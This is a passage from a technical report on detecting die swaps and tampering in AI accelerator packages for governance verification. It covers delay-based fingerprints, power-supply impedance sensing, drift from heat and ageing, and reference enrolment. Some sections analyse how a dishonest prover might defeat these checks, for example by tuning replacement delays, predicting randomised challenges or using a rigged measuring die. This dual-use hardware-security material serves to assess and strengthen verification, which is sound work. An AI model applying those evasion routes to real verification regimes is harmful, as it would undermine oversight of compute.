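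Their published error rate needs more caution. They fitted a bell curve to each set of distances and calculated that, with the limit set at 150.3 picoseconds, the chance of rejecting an unchanged package or accepting a different one would be 2.3 × 10⁻²⁴. This assumes that the curve holds far beyond the data, and the data already disagree with it. With a mean of 68.1 and a standard deviation of 9.8, the largest distance for an unchanged FPGA is

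(124.0 − 68.1) ÷ 9.8 ≈ 5.7 standard deviations

above the mean. A bell curve would produce a value that high about once in 170 million comparisons, but it turned up in 10,000.

Neither mistake occurred in 10,000 comparisons. The false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, and perhaps higher, since the comparisons reuse the same 20 FPGAs. At 3 in 10,000, checking four million accelerators once would produce 1,200 false alarms. A second measurement would probably clear many of them, but a verifier would want data from thousands of packages before opening an expensive accelerator because of one reading.

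### What a replaced die would change

Deric and Holcomb compared whole FPGAs, which differ in both dies and in the interposer, and did not replace any dies. A swap would change one die and leave the measuring die in place, so the fingerprint would change by less than 847.7 picoseconds. How much less depends on which part the variation comes from.

Two of Deric and Holcomb's experiments help to show whether the variation comes mostly from the interposer wires or from the transistors. In one, they timed the same wires with bits that changed from 1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, which uses different transistors at both ends. In the other, they sent the signals in the opposite direction. If the wires supplied most of the variation, the new fingerprints should have resembled the old ones, but the correlations between them were only 0.054 and 0.045. Deric and Holcomb conclude that the transistors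 contribute much of the variation, so replacing the sending die would change the fingerprint.

Suppose the sending die supplies half of the variation. Replacing it alone would give an average distance of about

848 × √0.5 ≈ 600 picoseconds.

If it supplied only a tenth, the distance would be about 270, still well above the limit of 150. So a swap should be visible even if the share is small, as long as the receiving die is the original.

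To hide the swap, an attacker would have to tune the replacement die's delays to within a few picoseconds of the original's. The attacker would not know the target values, because the measurements exist only on the receiving die. Deric and Holcomb think this would be very difficult but decline to say what a well-equipped adversary could do.

The method could in principle extend to memory. An HBM4 stack has about seven times as many data lines as the number of wires measured, and it can return a pattern the processor has just written to it. Receivers on Intel's links between dies already contain adjustable delays, which users cannot control. An accelerator maker might be able to use such circuits through firmware, without adding a sensor, but nobody seems to have published an attempt.

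MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that helped to fund the work, received a US patent on the idea in June 2026. MITRE's *Delay-based Physical Unclonable Functions for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026) describes a chiplet that requests a signal from another through the interposer and uses the first signature it measures as the baseline for all later ones. The InterPUF scheme in the previous section uses a similar delay measurement inside the interposer, but so far only in simulation.

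Eavesdropping on the wires is harder to detect than a swap. Deric and Holcomb estimated that a physical probe would slow a wire by about 4 per cent, but did not test one. A 2025 dissertation, *Evaluation of Defense and Attack Strategies for Chiplet-Based Systems*, found that delay sensors did not protect adequately against a laser probe, because noise and local heating masked the change.

### Disturbing the shared power supply

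The delay method needs a signal wire between the measuring die and its neighbour. *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) removes that requirement by using the power supply, which reaches every die. A grant for research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the approach behind the guarantee processor described earlier, partly funded the work.

One approach is to measure impedance, which is how much the supply voltage moves when the current drawn changes. At low frequencies, impedance depends mostly on the voltage regulator and capacitors on the circuit board. At high frequencies, it depends mostly on the interposer and dies, because their transistors and fine wires store small amounts of charge. Adding, removing or rerouting a circuit changes how much charge they store, and therefore the impedance, even if the circuit never switches on.

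A measurement has five steps:

1. The verifier selects a set of frequencies, some actuators and some sensors on the measuring die. An actuator is a circuit that wastes power on purpose, in this case a chain of 10,000 inverters.
2. The actuators switch on and off at the first frequency, which makes the voltage of the shared supply ripple.
3. Each sensor launches a signal into a line of 128 delay elements and records how far it has travelled after a fixed time. A lower voltage slows the signal, so the sensor's count falls.
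4. The actuators stop and the sensors take a second reading. The difference between the two readings is the response at that frequency.
5. The measuring die repeats this at every frequency, and the verifier compares the resulting profile with the reference.

The team calls one recorded set of readings a trace. They tested the method on an AMD VU37P, an FPGA with three programmable dies and HBM in one package. The first die took the measurements while the team changed the configuration of the others.

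| What the team changed | Where | Traces per set |
|---|---|---|
| The whole circuit: an encryption circuit, a Fourier transform or a small neural network | The neighbouring die | 500 |
| The number of interposer links in use, 129 or 133 | Between the measuring die and its neighbour | 1,000 |
| The routing of a circuit that kept the same function | Two dies away | 500 |
| A Trojan, or hidden malicious circuit, added to the encryption circuit | The neighbouring die | 500 |

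The Trojan came from a public collection of test cases and leaks the encryption key through a pattern in the power consumption. Monfared and colleagues conclude that their method detects both the Trojan and the altered use of the interposer. In the first test they compared average distances from a reference design, and in the others they used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference:

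t = (m₁ − m₂) ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average of a set of traces, s their standard deviation and n their number. By convention, hardware-security researchers treat |t| > 4.5 as evidence that the two sets differ. When the team compared two sets of traces from the same Trojan-free circuit, |t| stayed below 4.5, as it should.

The threshold shows that a difference is real, not that it is large. With 500 traces a set and equal standard deviations, t reaches 4.5 when the averages differ by

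4.5 × √(2/500) ≈ 0.28 standard deviations.

With 50,000 traces, a difference a tenth as large would be enough. More data makes the test more sensitive to a swapped die, but equally to harmless changes such as a slightly warmer room. A verifier therefore needs a second limit, based on how much untampered packages change over months of use, but the experiments do not provide one.

The team also used the Wasserstein distance, because the readings may not follow a bell curve. They set a separate limit at each frequency, which an unchanged circuit would exceed 1 per cent of the time. Over 50 independent frequencies, an unchanged package would exceed the limit at least once with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 per cent, so a single crossing does not justify an alarm.

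### What the FPGA tests leave open

Reprogramming an FPGA changes which of its transistors and wires are in use, but the silicon, microbumps and interposer stay the same. In the interposer test, the team connected four more of the existing wires to active circuits, without cutting, adding or tapping any wires.

Swapping a die could be easier to detect than these changes, because it replaces every transistor in the die and every joint underneath it. But if the replacement has the same design, only manufacturing variation would distinguish the two. The ChipletQuake tests do not cover that case, and Deric and Holcomb's results are better evidence there because their 20 FPGAs all carried the same design.

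The Trojan result may not carry over to custom chips either. An FPGA uses far more transistors than a custom chip for the same logic, so a Trojan on an FPGA is physically larger and should be easier to detect. This test therefore doesn't show that the method could find a six-transistor gate like the one in the licensing example.

A more serious gap for a verifier is that the team did not alter the HBM in the package, although memory stacks are the easiest dies to substitute. Monfared and colleagues note that the interposer can have separate power planes for the logic and the memory interfaces. If it does, sensors on the logic supply might respond only weakly to a change in a memory stack.

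The team found that the response also weakens with distance from the measuring die, and suggests larger actuators and more traces as a remedy. A GB100 is probably a harder case than an FPGA because its supply must deliver around a thousand amperes with very little ripple, so the same actuator would disturb it less. But the team's eight actuators contain 80,000 inverters in total, which need only 160,000 transistors, so a designer could add many more.

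An accelerator already in service has no ChipletQuake circuit and can't get one by reprogramming, but an external instrument is an alternative. *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023) describes sending sine waves into a circuit board's power network and measuring what comes back. Recycled and counterfeit chips had a different impedance from genuine ones, and the chips did not have to run any test software. That work concerned single chips, and nobody appears to have shown that the method can tell one die from its neighbours inside a package.

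There also appears to be no published test of either method on an AI accelerator, or on any package before and after someone physically replaced a die. The obvious experiment would be to enrol some packages, have a rework laboratory replace a memory stack in half of them and remove and refit the original stack in a few others, then measure all the packages again. The refitted packages would show whether the method detects a different die or only the effects of heat and new solder.

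### Heat, load and age

Temperature affected the delay method within half an hour. Deric and Holcomb filled the FPGA with power-wasting circuits, which warmed it by 24.6 °C and lengthened the average delay by 24.6 picoseconds. Pairing the wires cancels a slowdown that both share, but the wires responded unequally, by between 0.645 and 1.384 picoseconds per degree. If the most and least sensitive wires formed a pair, its difference would shift by

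(1.384 − 0.645) × 24.6 ≈ 18 picoseconds,

about three times the typical difference between two FPGAs for one pair.

Without a correction, the same FPGA measured hot and cold looked almost as different as two separate FPGAs. Deric and Holcomb corrected for this by recording how strongly each wire responds when the average delay changes. This method removed most of the error and needs no temperature sensor. An enrolment station would therefore have to measure each package at several temperatures.

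The sensors on the measuring die also respond unevenly to heat. Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues, who include the ChipletQuake team, placed 79 delay-line sensors across one FPGA and varied its temperature from 0 to 80 °C (*NonSense*, 2026). Some sensors sped up as the chip warmed while others slowed down, so a single correction for the whole die would not work.

Ageing had an even larger effect. They ran another FPGA at 85 °C with its supply voltage 20 per cent too high for 535 hours, letting it cool to 25 °C for each reading. The count from a delay-line sensor fell 44 per cent, from 58.0 to 32.4. The frequency of a ring oscillator, a simpler timing circuit on the same chip, fell only 2.6 per cent. How far a reference drifts evidently depends a great deal on the sensor's design.

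Deric and Holcomb's ageing test was much milder. It lasted about three hours at no more than 50 °C and compared wires held at 0 between measurements with wires held at 1. The two groups did not diverge, but this is weak evidence about how wires would age in an accelerator that runs hot for five years.

Slow drift should affect ChipletQuake less than the raw sensor reading suggests, because the method subtracts a reading taken with the actuators off from one taken with them on, which removes much of the drift. It also recalibrates at intervals. Nobody has reported whether these corrections are enough after hundreds of hours of stress. A manufacturer could also reduce later drift by stressing the chip before enrolment, since Cetin and colleagues found that 78 per cent of the fall in the count came in the first 100 hours. Had their chip been stressed for 100 hours before enrolment, the count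 would have started at about 38 and then fallen by 15 per cent instead of 44. The stress would use up some of the accelerator's life, though, and a plant would have to find room for it.

ChipletQuake's response also depends on how the neighbouring dies are configured, which is why the method can distinguish an encryption circuit from a neural network. An accelerator that has switched off some compute units to save power may give a different profile from one with all of them on. The verifier would therefore have to specify a test state, with fixed firmware and no other work running, and confirm that the accelerator was in it.

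### Who records the reference

The verifier must enrol each package separately, preferably at final test, before the package leaves its supervision, because a reference measurement from another unit of the same model can't be used. In Deric and Holcomb's data, the delays of two FPGAs with identical designs differed by many times the measurement noise. ChipletQuake's published tests include no comparison between units.

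ChipletQuake took about 65 minutes to collect 500 traces at 50 frequencies, although much of that time went to sending data over a slow serial link. At that speed, a plant that makes four million accelerators a year would need about 500 test stations running day and night to record one profile of each. A faster link should considerably reduce the number of stations.

The prover must not be able to replace the reference measurements, or it could swap a die and enrol the package again. Deric and Holcomb propose that the device store its own first measurements. This is convenient for an owner who wants to detect tampering by others, but in a governance agreement the verifier should hold a copy in its own register, under the package's serial number and the measuring die's public key. The register has to stay secret, because a leak would give an attacker the values that a replacement die has to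 match.

Because readings drift, genuine packages will eventually fail a check against an old reference in the register, but regularly updating the reference could hide a swap. Frequent measurements help, since ageing should change the readings gradually and a new die should make them jump. The verifier could accept small changes, investigate jumps and limit the total change since assembly. After a repair or a long period without readings, it would have to confirm by some other method that the parts are right, then supervise a new enrolment.

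Deric and Holcomb assume that the measuring die is trustworthy, and ChipletQuake assumes one trusted die that checks the rest. If the prover designed that die, it could be built to return the enrolled values whatever the package contains. A signature identifies the die, but the verifier also needs delayered samples to show that the measuring circuit reports what it measures. Having each compute die measure the other adds no protection if the same company designed both, and AuthenTree's shared checks have the same limitation.

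ChipletQuake tries to prevent a dishonest party from replaying old answers by choosing the actuators, sensors and frequencies at random for each check. This challenge may be weaker than the number of combinations suggests, because a power network responds to several small disturbances at once roughly as it would to the sum of each one separately. For the 32 actuators and 32 sensors in one of the team's layouts and 50 frequencies, a prover could measure

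32 × 32 × 50 = 51,200 individual responses

before the swap and add them up to predict the answer to most challenges. At one second each, that would take about 14 hours. The sensors are not perfectly linear, so the prediction would contain errors, and nobody has tested whether a verifier could distinguish them from ordinary noise.

A die that was wrong at enrolment becomes part of the reference. Suppose the invented licensing package from earlier went through a supervised enrolment with its bypass gate already in both compute dies. Every later measurement would match. The verifier would correctly conclude that nobody had altered the package since it left the plant, and better sensors would increase its confidence, but the measurements would not reveal the bypass.
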